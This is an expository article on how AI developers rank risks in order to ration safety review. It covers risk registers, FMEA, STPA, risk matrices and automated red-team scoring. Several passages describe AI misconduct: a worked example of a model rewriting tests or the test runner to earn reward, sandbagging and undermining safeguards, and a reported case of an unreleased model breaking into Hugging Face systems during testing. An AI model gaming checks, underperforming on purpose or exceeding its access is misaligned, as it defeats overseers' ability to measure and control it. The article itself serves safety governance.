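# Risk-based prioritisation of safety review in AI development

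## Why safety review has to be rationed

Risk-based prioritisation of safety review means using the size of each risk to decide which parts of an AI developer's work a qualified person will examine. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build their models in training runs, computations that can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. Each run also involves datasets, practice tasks, tests, software changes and decisions about who may use the resulting model. A fault in any of these can make a model dangerous or hide the danger from the people testing it. Few people can recognise such faults, so a developer lists what could go wrong in a risk inventory, or risk register, ranks the entries, and has its reviewers examine the highest-ranked ones first.

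### What gets reviewed, and by whom

A model learns first from large collections of text and then from training environments, which are simulated tasks such as repairing a program. Software scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Reviewers need to check whether the data teach something harmful and whether the scoring software rewards the intended behaviour or a shortcut to it. They also need to check the evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do, because a dangerous model can pass a faulty test. Finally, they need to check the code that runs the training, computes the scores and limits what a model can access.

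The developer then decides whether to deploy the model internally, for staff to use, and whether to release it to customers. Internal deployment often begins well before the public sees the model, and it matters more than its low public profile suggests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models the companies had not yet released.

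The developer's own safety team usually has the fullest access to all this. Internal auditors, who report outside the chain of command of the teams they examine, can check whether those teams followed the company's rules. Outside evaluators include private organisations and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits both government bodies with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. The paper also identifies two weaknesses in leaving safety review to the developer: its staff cannot foresee every risk their system poses to the outside world, and a company eager to ship may press its safety team to narrow a review or sign off early.

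Most outside reviewers work from public information, and a developer that grants deeper access can largely decide its timing and scope. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to embed independent evaluators with access close to that of employees. More access will not end the shortage, though. Brundage and colleagues expect some of the cost of auditing to remain however much of it developers and auditors automate, so outside auditors must also choose where to focus their effort.

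### How output outgrew the reviewers

Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic also said the daily volume of code per engineer, averaged over the three months to the end of September, was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not define "contribution" and acknowledged that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics.

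There is reason to be careful with the 45-fold figure. For the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer over 2024, and it conceded that even this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A jump from eightfold to 45-fold in a single quarter implies either a startling acceleration or a different way of counting, and an outsider cannot tell which. But the gap between code and productivity matters less to a reviewer than to an investor, because a reviewer has to read even superfluous code before dismissing it. Hiring does not explain the rise, since the figure is per engineer.

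Google also reports a rising share, with AI writing 25% of its code in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026. In *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, Thubron collects these and similar claims from other firms and warns that they are not always comparable, because some companies count new code and others count shipped code or any work that AI assisted. These shares are also weaker evidence that review is scarce than the volume of code would be, because they don't measure how much code there is to review.

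Anthropic's figures on its own workforce bear more directly on attention. In March 2026, its AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, together worked more hours than its human staff for the first time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents still spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a human to give an instruction or an approval. These figures also come only from the company, but a firm that sells the agents has little obvious motive to exaggerate how long they sit idle.

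The best independent measurement comes from outside the AI laboratories, in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. Output was counted in pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a colleague traditionally reads before they are added to the product. Output per developer roughly doubled, but the number of reviewers did not keep up with the total number of pull requests.

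| Measure in the study by He and colleagues | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer therefore doubled, and the amount of reading grew even more, because the median pull request went from 35 changed lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had time to read only a fairly fixed amount carefully, and to have approved the rest with little scrutiny.

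It is less clear whether this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later withdrew did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though they note that the measure misses many defects and incidents. This is even less reassuring for safety review, because developers withdraw a change after noticing that something broke, and a training environment that rewards cheating may break nothing that anyone notices.

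Developers already use automated review heavily to reduce the load on human reviewers. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and concluded that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. It would have missed the rest, and the reviewer and the author of most of the code are versions of the same model. Automation can take over much of the routine reading, but someone still has to decide which of the remaining work a person should look at.

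Public records from open-source software give a rougher picture but cover many more projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects, though a maintainer may read a change without leaving a record. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

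Bodkin and colleagues compared human review in AI projects across 224 organisations in early 2024 and in the nine months to June 2026, with mixed results. The share of pull requests that received a human review held near 80% throughout for those with no detectable AI involvement. For those with traceable AI use, it was about eight percentage points lower at the median, but that gap disappears when the researchers weight projects by their number of contributors instead of letting the busiest projects dominate. Review fell most clearly among 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, from about 50% to under 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects that stayed active throughout. Over the same period, these accounts' share of all merged changes rose from under 5% to 15%. The researchers selected the accounts by volume and did not establish how much AI they use.

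Where people did review code, they left about four comments per thousand lines in early 2024. By June 2026 the rate had dropped to 46% of that level for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues call this suggestive of reduced attention. That seems the right strength of claim, because the line counts include machine-generated files and better code would also attract fewer comments. The data also come from open-source projects, where work differs from that inside a frontier laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues report that no frontier laboratory publishes figures on how well its staff understand what its agents produce. The case that safety review is scarce thus rests on the companies' own reports of volume and on independent studies of ordinary code review elsewhere. The two agree, and there is no obvious reason why training environments or release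 decisions, which need rarer expertise, should be easier to cover.

### Where the remedy came from

Internal auditors faced this shortage long before AI developers did. A bank with ten auditors and two hundred branches and departments would traditionally audit each unit in rotation, perhaps once every four years, and give a quiet back office as much time as the trading desk. Every unit was visited, but the auditors spent most of their year where little could go wrong. The profession gradually moved to risk-based plans, in which the head of audit lists the units, judges how much harm each could do, and schedules frequent visits to the riskier ones and few to the rest. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international standard-setter, now requires audit departments to base their plans on a documented risk assessment that they renew at least once a year. However, under a purely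 risk-based plan, auditors may never visit a unit that everyone wrongly thinks is safe, whereas under rotation they would eventually have reached it.

ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, sets out a standard procedure for producing such a ranking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how its steps apply to AI. An organisation first sets the scope of the exercise and the criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies risks by looking at their sources, the events that might follow, the existing controls and the consequences. Next it analyses how likely and how serious each risk is, evaluates the results against the criteria, and treats the risks it finds unacceptable. Besides mitigation, treatment includes passing a risk to someone else or knowingly accepting it,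 neither of which reduces the harm. The standard defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes beneficial effects. Safety engineers generally prefer the narrower definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

### The basic terms in one example

Suppose a developer builds a training environment in which a model repairs faulty programs and earns a reward when a program passes its tests. The model might learn to rewrite the tests instead. *Likelihood* is the chance that this happens, which the safety team might put at 20% for the coming training run. *Severity* is the amount of harm if it does, which might be forty working days spent finding the problem and retraining the model. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of eight working days. Real harms can include injury and death, and are harder to measure on a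 single scale.

Now the team installs a program that blocks changes to the test files, which the team estimates will prevent three out of four such failures. The likelihood drops to 5% and the expected loss to two days. The risk that remains after accounting for existing safeguards is called the *residual risk*. This estimate of it depends on the program working as well as the team believes.

*Review* is the general word for a qualified person examining a piece of work and judging whether it is safe to continue. Here, someone reads the scoring code and a sample of the model's attempts. Brundage and colleagues define two more specific terms. An *evaluation* is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. The team might give the trained model two hundred new repair jobs and count how often it touches the tests. An *audit* is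 a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims by a qualified party, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor would check the logs to confirm that the block was on for the whole run. A model can do well in the evaluation while the developer fails the audit, if the block was off for a week and the model happened not to tamper with the tests.

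### From a list to a decision

The auditors' plan and the ISO sequence together give AI developers five steps. The developer first lists what could go wrong and where. It then scores the entries, usually by likelihood and severity, and ranks them. Third, it allocates its reviewers' hours according to the ranking. Fourth, it schedules the reviews, since a fault in a training environment is much easier to fix before the training run than after release. Fifth, it decides in advance how to respond if a reviewer finds the problem that everyone feared. Each step uses only the output of the previous one, so a failure that nobody listed is never scored and gets no review time.

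## Building the risk inventory

Developers fill a risk inventory partly by copying risks others have documented and partly by working out how their own systems could fail. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the inventory also record the scope, assumptions and methods of the search, and every later change. Without that record, a reader who finds no entry for a risk cannot tell whether the developers considered and rejected it or never thought of it.

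### Published lists and past incidents

A developer can draw on many existing lists of risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that there are at least 74 AI risk taxonomies, or classified lists of risks. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) catalogues over 1,700 risks. The lists classify risks by different criteria, such as stage of development in IBM's AI Risk Atlas and source in a Chinese government framework. A developer that merges several lists will find the same risk under different names and at different levels of detail.

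The taxonomy from Eticas, an auditing firm, has 70 subcategories in ten categories. It separates each risk from the mechanisms that produce it, which is its most useful feature for a reviewer. Leakage of personal data, for example, has three mechanisms. A model may reveal data that someone entered while using it, reproduce data from its training, or carry one customer's data over to another. Each mechanism needs its own test, and a mechanism without one appears as an empty slot in the taxonomy. Eticas has tests for the first two mechanisms but not yet for leakage between customers.

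Old public test results for GPT-4 show why this detail matters. When the tester simply asked for an email address, the model revealed it in none of the trials. It revealed the address in 51% of trials after seeing one example of a model disclosing such data, and in 84% after seeing three. A reviewer whose register said only "leaks personal data" could have tried only the simple request, seen no leak, and closed the entry. Eticas publishes a few worked examples like this one but keeps most of its test designs private, so outsiders can check which risks it lists more easily than how well it tests for them.

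More generally, taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness, as Ziosi and colleagues warn, citing Koessler and Schuett (2023). A general list will not include a particular laboratory's faulty log or badly timed meeting, and a team that has worked through several hundred rows may feel it has finished looking for risks.

Past incidents provide more concrete entries. The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor at the OECD collect cases from many companies. Many such databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that attracted publicity, which are not necessarily the most likely or most harmful. They also omit kinds of failure that have not happened yet. A developer's own records of incidents and near misses are probably a better source, since they concern its own systems and include events that never reached the press.

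### Asking experts and attacking the model

Experts can suggest risks that are not in any database. In the structured what-if technique, a workshop leader offers prompts such as "timing" or "amount", and the group turns them into questions such as "What if the training run lasts twice as long as planned?" In a fishbone analysis, the group starts with a harm, such as the theft of a model, and works backwards to its possible causes. Koessler and Schuett consider the fishbone useful when uncertainty is high, but poorly suited to risks that arise from complicated interactions, such as competition between developers. The results of both techniques depend heavily on who takes part.

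Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to expose its failures. The attackers usually work from a list, checking whether the model will help with known kinds of misuse. They can also run an open-ended search and report anything dangerous they find. Findings from an open-ended search reach the inventory only if someone is responsible for turning them into entries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) looked for a commitment of this sort in the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. No company scored above 10% for feeding red-team findings into its models of how harm could occur.

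### Starting from parts or from decisions

Engineers in older industries have developed methods for examining a system piece by piece, so that finding risks depends less on what people happen to think of. The most familiar is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst divides the system into components, asks how each could fail, and records the causes, effects and existing controls. Many analysts then rank the failures by a risk priority number.

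In the training environment described earlier, a model repairs faulty programs while a blocking program stops it from changing the test files. An FMEA of the blocking program would note that it might crash, fail to start, or overlook test files in an unusual folder. Each entry is useful, and an engineer can check it in an afternoon.

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts instead from control actions, meaning the commands and decisions that keep a system safe. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, and then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe:

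- nobody takes the action when it is needed;
- someone takes it when it is harmful;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

The analyst then works out why a controller might behave this way, for instance because a warning arrived late or the controller misread it.

In the example, the important control action is an engineer's order to stop the training run. Suppose the blocking program works perfectly and logs every attempt to change a test file. After hundreds of failed attempts, the model learns to alter the program that runs the tests, which nobody had thought to protect. The logged attempts were a warning, but the engineer reads the log on Mondays, and the run lasted from Tuesday to Friday. Because no component failed, an analyst listing component failures could easily miss this problem, whereas one doing an STPA has to ask what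 happens if the stop order comes too late.

STPA's extra coverage makes its diagrams harder to keep current, because they have to include people and their routines as well as software. In a laboratory that reorganises its training every few weeks, a diagram soon goes out of date. It also covers only the controllers that the analyst thought to draw. Ziosi and colleagues cite several researchers, including Mylius, who applied STPA to frontier AI in 2025, for the point that risk managers must look beyond a system's intended uses.

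Ziosi and colleagues caution that the classical methods suit bounded, predictable systems better than general-purpose AI. One adaptation they describe, by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), starts from aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do), and traces how these could lead to harm. It probably makes sense for a developer with little time to use FMEA for individual safeguards and STPA for the few decisions that could stop a dangerous run or release.

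### From one entry to things a person can review

A reviewer cannot tell from an entry such as "misuse of cyber capabilities" what to examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get from such an entry to specific things to review. Its sample register has five entries, each with a rating and a trend, though only two give the date of the last assessment. One of the highest-rated risks is that outsiders misuse a model's offensive cyber capabilities to carry out a catastrophic attack. Its trend is upward, and it was last assessed in the final quarter of 2025.

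The audit team first maps the pathways by which someone could use the model for a serious cyberattack. One pathway might begin with a criminal who opens an ordinary customer account, and another with a state that steals the model. The team then breaks each pathway into steps. For the criminal to succeed, the model must be capable of serious hacking, the company must release it anyway, the criminal must get past its refusals, and the company must fail to notice or stop the attack in time.

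At each step the company has, or should have, a safeguard, and Gomez and colleagues call these places control points. The safeguards and decisions at the control points become candidates for review, which internal auditors call auditable units. The developer will later divide its reviewers' time among these units. Gomez and colleagues give five examples for this entry.

| Control point | Reviewable unit | What the reviewer needs to establish |
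|---|---|---|
| Identifying the capability | Cyber capability evaluation | The tests detect offensive capability before release |
| Deciding on release | Governance of deployment decisions | The people who decide give cyber risk proper weight |
| Restricting outputs | Safety classifier, a program that blocks harmful answers | It keeps working when people try to evade it |
| Detecting misuse | Monitoring after deployment | It picks up patterns of misuse among real users |
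| Responding | Incident response | The company can contain a confirmed case and repair the damage |

A reviewer can examine each of these, ask for records and test whether it works. The incident response team would also have to deal with a stolen model or with help given to someone building a biological weapon, so one review of the team is relevant to several entries in the register. The method can reveal ordinary weaknesses. In Gomez and colleagues' hypothetical audit finding, the company's standard retention rules had deleted important conversation records before anyone could investigate an incident.

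The wording of the entry still limits what the team will find, and this one concerns misuse by outsiders. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing it, with no outside criminal involved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Reviewers working through the table would have checked whether the capability evaluation gave accurate results, but the table would not have led them to ask whether the model could escape from the evaluation. Gomez and colleagues offer their register only as a sample, and a full one could include an entry for this risk if someone had thought of it beforehand.

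### How OpenAI and the European Union choose

No company puts 1,700 risks through this procedure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for the capabilities the company prepares for in advance. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that the capability adds a danger that did not exist before. "Severe" means at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

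Three tracked categories pass the test: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI has established evaluations and two capability thresholds for these categories. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and it needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards during development too.

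Five more areas could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet all the criteria, and OpenAI calls these research categories:

- long-range autonomy;
- sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability;
- autonomous replication and adaptation;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological risks.

For these OpenAI says it is still developing threat models and evaluations. The announcement sets no deadline for that work.

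OpenAI may soon replace these categories. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. The company had just concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. It still applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement, so the 2025 categories were still in use at the start of September 2026.

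The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Signatories must also list other risks that their model could pose, such as those to public health, safety and fundamental rights, using what they know about the model and similar ones, including past incidents. They then examine the nature and sources of each of these risks and decide which are systemic, roughly meaning large enough to affect society widely.

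Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code's list of possible risk sources covers a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances and the context of its use. They find that many companies' own frameworks deal mainly with capabilities and certain propensities, and less systematically with affordances and deployment. This gap is serious because a model that can write attack software poses a very different risk once a developer gives it internet access and a company password.

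### What gets left off

Which risks are on the list depends heavily on who writes it, as the example of persuasion shows. OpenAI's December 2023 framework included persuasion as one of four tracked categories, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 and said it would handle such risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A separate document that the company published in May 2026, explaining how its practices meet California's law and the EU Code, includes the subject again under the name "harmful manipulation".

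Andrew Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026) uses this history to explain what he calls orphan risks, which matter to society but drop out of companies' formal risk management. Maynard compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He argues that four filters determine which risks stay in the frameworks companies write for themselves: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Persuasion does badly on at least the first two, since its harms build up slowly across many people and are hard to attribute to one model. Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation suddenly became more likely between the two documents; the difference was that regulators had begun to influence the list.

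Maynard rewrote the paper from a draft he had produced with Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, one of the four companies he compares. But the dates and categories are on the public record, and they support his account of persuasion well. They don't show that OpenAI ignored the risk in the meantime. Maynard accepts that its other measures were real, but he objects that they had no published thresholds or responses fixed in advance. The return was also only partial, because manipulation came back only in the document written for regulators, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

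Stelling and colleagues found that thin inventories are common. They scored each company's framework on how well it commits the company to classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones and modelling how harm could occur. The median score for risk identification was 16%. OpenAI scored highest, at 32%, and Cohere, Naver and Microsoft scored lowest, at 7%. A company that adopted the group's best provision on each point would have scored 47%. Nine of the 12 companies monitored between two and four areas of risk, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out.

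All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on processes for finding unidentified kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal some, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". OpenAI appears to have regressed, because the first version of its framework, published in 2023, included a process for identifying unknown categories of catastrophic risk.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The benchmark comes from SaferAI, the researchers' own organisation, which helped G42 write its framework. The scores also predate Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026. These limitations don't explain why all 12 companies scored near zero, since a company that had such a process would have good reason to mention it.

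Gomez and colleagues observe that current external assurance largely leaves out the risks of using a powerful model internally before release. An inventory built around customers and deployment would also miss these risks. The model that attacked Hugging Face was in internal use before release at the time.

### A short list or a long one

When OpenAI's shorter list appeared, some experts praised its clearer categories and stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication, while others were worried (Fortune, 2025). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

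The main reason to keep the inventory short is that reviewers have limited attention. A reviewer who spent one working day on each risk in the MIT repository would need more than seven years to cover them all. Each of OpenAI's tracked categories needs evaluations, thresholds, safeguards and reports for a committee of senior safety staff, and no company could build all that for hundreds of risks. Measurability matters for a similar reason, since a reviewer can do little more than express concern about a risk if nobody can say what evidence would show that it is growing.

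Including only measurable risks can become circular. Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication from its framework partly because studies of them lack mature methods. That is a fair assessment, but a company that excludes a risk on this basis has less reason to fund the studies that would justify including it. OpenAI's research categories are a reasonable answer because they keep a risk listed while someone works out how to measure it.

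They also show the problem with using measurability to decide priority. Two of the research categories are sandbagging and undermining safeguards. A model that deliberately does badly in a cyber evaluation will appear to fall below the High threshold, and OpenAI may then release it without the safeguards it needs. A risk that is hard to measure can therefore invalidate the measurements of a more measurable one. Such risks belong near the top of the list even while the tests for them are poor.

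Separating the inventory from the set of risks that receive full treatment resolves much of the dispute. Writing down a risk, the reason for setting it aside and a date for reconsidering it takes perhaps ten minutes, whereas building an evaluation can take months. A developer can therefore keep a long inventory and a short list of priorities, provided that someone rereads the entries it has set aside when a model gains a new capability or another company has an accident. Developers should publish their reasons for setting risks aside where possible. Cohere's reasons for leaving out autonomy are open to challenge, but it has stated them, so outside researchers can respond with better evidence.

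## Scoring and ranking the risks

A developer that keeps a long inventory of risks and a short list of priorities needs a rule for choosing which risks go on the short list. Most rules give each risk a number or a grade. The rules differ in how much the team must know beforehand, and all of them can rank two risks in the wrong order.

### Expected harm

The plainest rule multiplies the chance of a failure by the loss it would cause:

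expected harm = probability × loss

In the training environment described earlier, the team expected to lose eight working days to a model that tampers with its tests, or two once a program blocked most attempts. Suppose the inventory also lists theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team puts the chance of theft at 0.1% over the same period and the loss at the equivalent of 50,000 working days. The expected harm is 50 days, so theft ranks well above tampering, although tampering is fifty times as likely even with the blocker.

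To use the rule, the team must make two estimates that it may have little basis for, and measure a stolen model and a wasted week in the same unit. But the result is an expected harm in that unit, so the team can compare it with the cost of a safeguard or check whether an error would change the ranking. For instance, if the true chance of theft is ten times lower than estimated, the expected harm is still five days and theft still ranks first.

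### The five-by-five matrix

Teams without such estimates usually grade each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity. They then look up the colour for that pair of grades on a grid, or multiply the grades to get a score. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents the grid as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first.

Multiplying the grades can rank risks wrongly because the grades show order but not how far apart the steps are. Suppose each step on both scales stands for a factor of ten. A risk with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores 5, and a risk with severity 2 and likelihood 3 scores 6. But the first risk carries ten times the expected harm of the second, since 10⁵ × 10¹ is ten times 10² × 10³. On scales like these the team should add the grades, which gives 6 and 5, the right order. Adding works only if a step means the same factor on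 both scales, and many organisations never define their steps that carefully. According to an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, no scientific method exists for setting the ranges, so many practitioners use whatever their company's guidance contains.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) takes an example from the risk analyst Tony Cox, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. It argues that both leaks would get the top frequency grade under a US military standard, because that grade has no upper limit. The standard would rate the small leak a medium risk and the large one a high risk, even though the small leak releases about 52 pounds a week, five times as much as the large one.

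### Cox's argument that a matrix can do worse than chance

Cox published a more general criticism in 2008. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate it with a two-by-two matrix. A risk that is high in both frequency and severity gets a high rating, a risk that is low in both gets a low rating, and a mixture gets medium. Cox then considered a set of risks for which

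frequency = z − severity

so that the more severe a risk is, the less often it occurs. Let both scales run from 0 to 1, let "high" begin at 0.5, and set z at 0.75. A risk with severity 0.35 and frequency 0.40 gets a low rating, and its expected harm is 0.14. A risk with severity 0.05 and frequency 0.70 gets a medium rating because it is frequent, but its expected harm is only 0.035.

The matrix puts every such pair on this line in the wrong order, because all the low-rated risks have an expected harm above 0.125 and all the medium-rated ones fall below it. Tossing a coin would be more accurate, since it would order each pair correctly half the time.

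Cox's result depends on a negative correlation between frequency and severity. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this correlation in many, if not most, situations where people use a risk matrix, because organisations have already worked to make the worst hazards rare. An AI developer that scores residual risk is likely to create the same correlation, since it puts its strongest safeguards where the harm would be greatest. The reversal also requires that middling risks carry more expected harm than both the frequent, mild ones and the rare, severe ones, as they do on Cox's line.

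Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data on 12 infection hazards from blood transfusion to test whether a risk matrix would rank smaller risks above larger ones. Likelihood and severity were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.81, but the matrix still put the medium risks above the low ones. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They recommend keeping the matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them. In the real data, however, the hazards rated "low" differed in expected harm by a factor of a thousand, so the matrix would not help a reviewer with time for only half of them decide which to review.

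Cox also set out three conditions for colouring a matrix consistently, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one. A small rise in likelihood and severity must not move a risk straight from green to red. Risks of equal size should share a colour, as far as a grid allows. These conditions mean that the whole row for the lowest likelihood must be green, including the cell for catastrophic severity.

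That result is alarming for a safety team, which would want theft of the weights on its priority list. It occurs because the lowest row normally extends down to a probability of zero, so the corner cell contains both catastrophes with a one-in-a-hundred chance and those with a one-in-a-billion chance. Colouring the cell red would exaggerate the one-in-a-billion risks. A better remedy is to divide the bottom row into bands that each cover a factor of ten, with a stated lower limit.

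### The risk priority number

Engineers who carry out a failure mode and effects analysis often multiply three grades, each from 1 to 10:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

The detection grade records how likely existing controls are to miss the failure before it does harm. It helps allocate review, because a fault that an alarm will reveal within a minute needs a human reviewer less than one that stays hidden. However, the grade is only as reliable as the analyst's knowledge of the controls. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, so an analyst who assumed it was would have given the failure too low a priority.

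Three grades from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different products. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900, while 24 combinations share the value 120. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 3 and detection 4 scores 120. So does one with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 5, which might be a frequent nuisance. An engineer who sorts a spreadsheet by this number may therefore rank a possible disaster below a nuisance because of a single point on one grade. As with the matrix, nothing guarantees that a step from 2 to 3 means the same on each scale, or that going from 1 to 2 doubles the danger.

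### Weighted scores in automated red-teaming

Automated testing produces findings faster than people can read them, so it needs a scoring rule too. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a system from Microsoft Research in which one AI model invents attacks, a target model responds, and a third model acts as the judge. When the judge finds a failure, it grades the severity, the "blast radius" (how far the damage could spread) and the reproducibility from 1 to 5, and states its confidence from 0 to 1. In the experiments the score was

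risk score = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × blast radius + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence)

Findings that score at least 4.2 receive priority P0, those from 3.2 up to 4.2 receive P1, those from 2.0 up to 3.2 receive P2, and the rest receive P3. The formula has no term for how likely a problem is to occur in real use, though reproducibility serves as a partial proxy. Zhang and colleagues present the weights and cut-offs as one possible policy, which users can change.

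A weighted sum avoids some of the large jumps that come from multiplying grades, but it lets a good mark on one measure make up for a bad mark on another. A failure with maximum severity and blast radius but minimum reproducibility reaches P0 only if the judge's confidence is 100%, and drops to P1 at 90%. A failure with severity 5, blast radius 3, reproducibility 1 and confidence 0.4 scores 3.1 and lands in P2, while one with severity 3, the same blast radius, and full marks for reproducibility and confidence scores 3.8 and lands in P1. That order suits an engineer who wants to fix confirmed bugs, but it is nearly the reverse of what someone allocating scarce human judgement needs, because a person could help most with a possible catastrophe on which the judge's confidence is low.

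CART uses a separate rule to decide which category of risk to test next. For each category, with *n* tests so far and *f* failures, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 from a Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution, then tests the category with the highest draw. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates, so draws for a little-tested category vary widely and it still has a chance of being picked. In one run of 99 rounds, 58 of the 87 tests after the initial scan went to two categories. The rule doesn't account for severity, so a category with frequent mild failures will get more tests than one with rare but disastrous failures.

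### How far raters agree

Every formula above uses the grades as given, but people often grade the same risk differently. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard that lists "significant variation between raters" among the limitations of risk matrices. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on AI. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which participants answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers over several rounds. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk, which cover most of the entries in MIT's AI Risk Repository.

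For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* gives the wording of the question. The researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, weighted by the points, to get the risk's expected severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points on the five levels, which has an expected severity of 2.55.

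| Risk in the study by Saeri and colleagues | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

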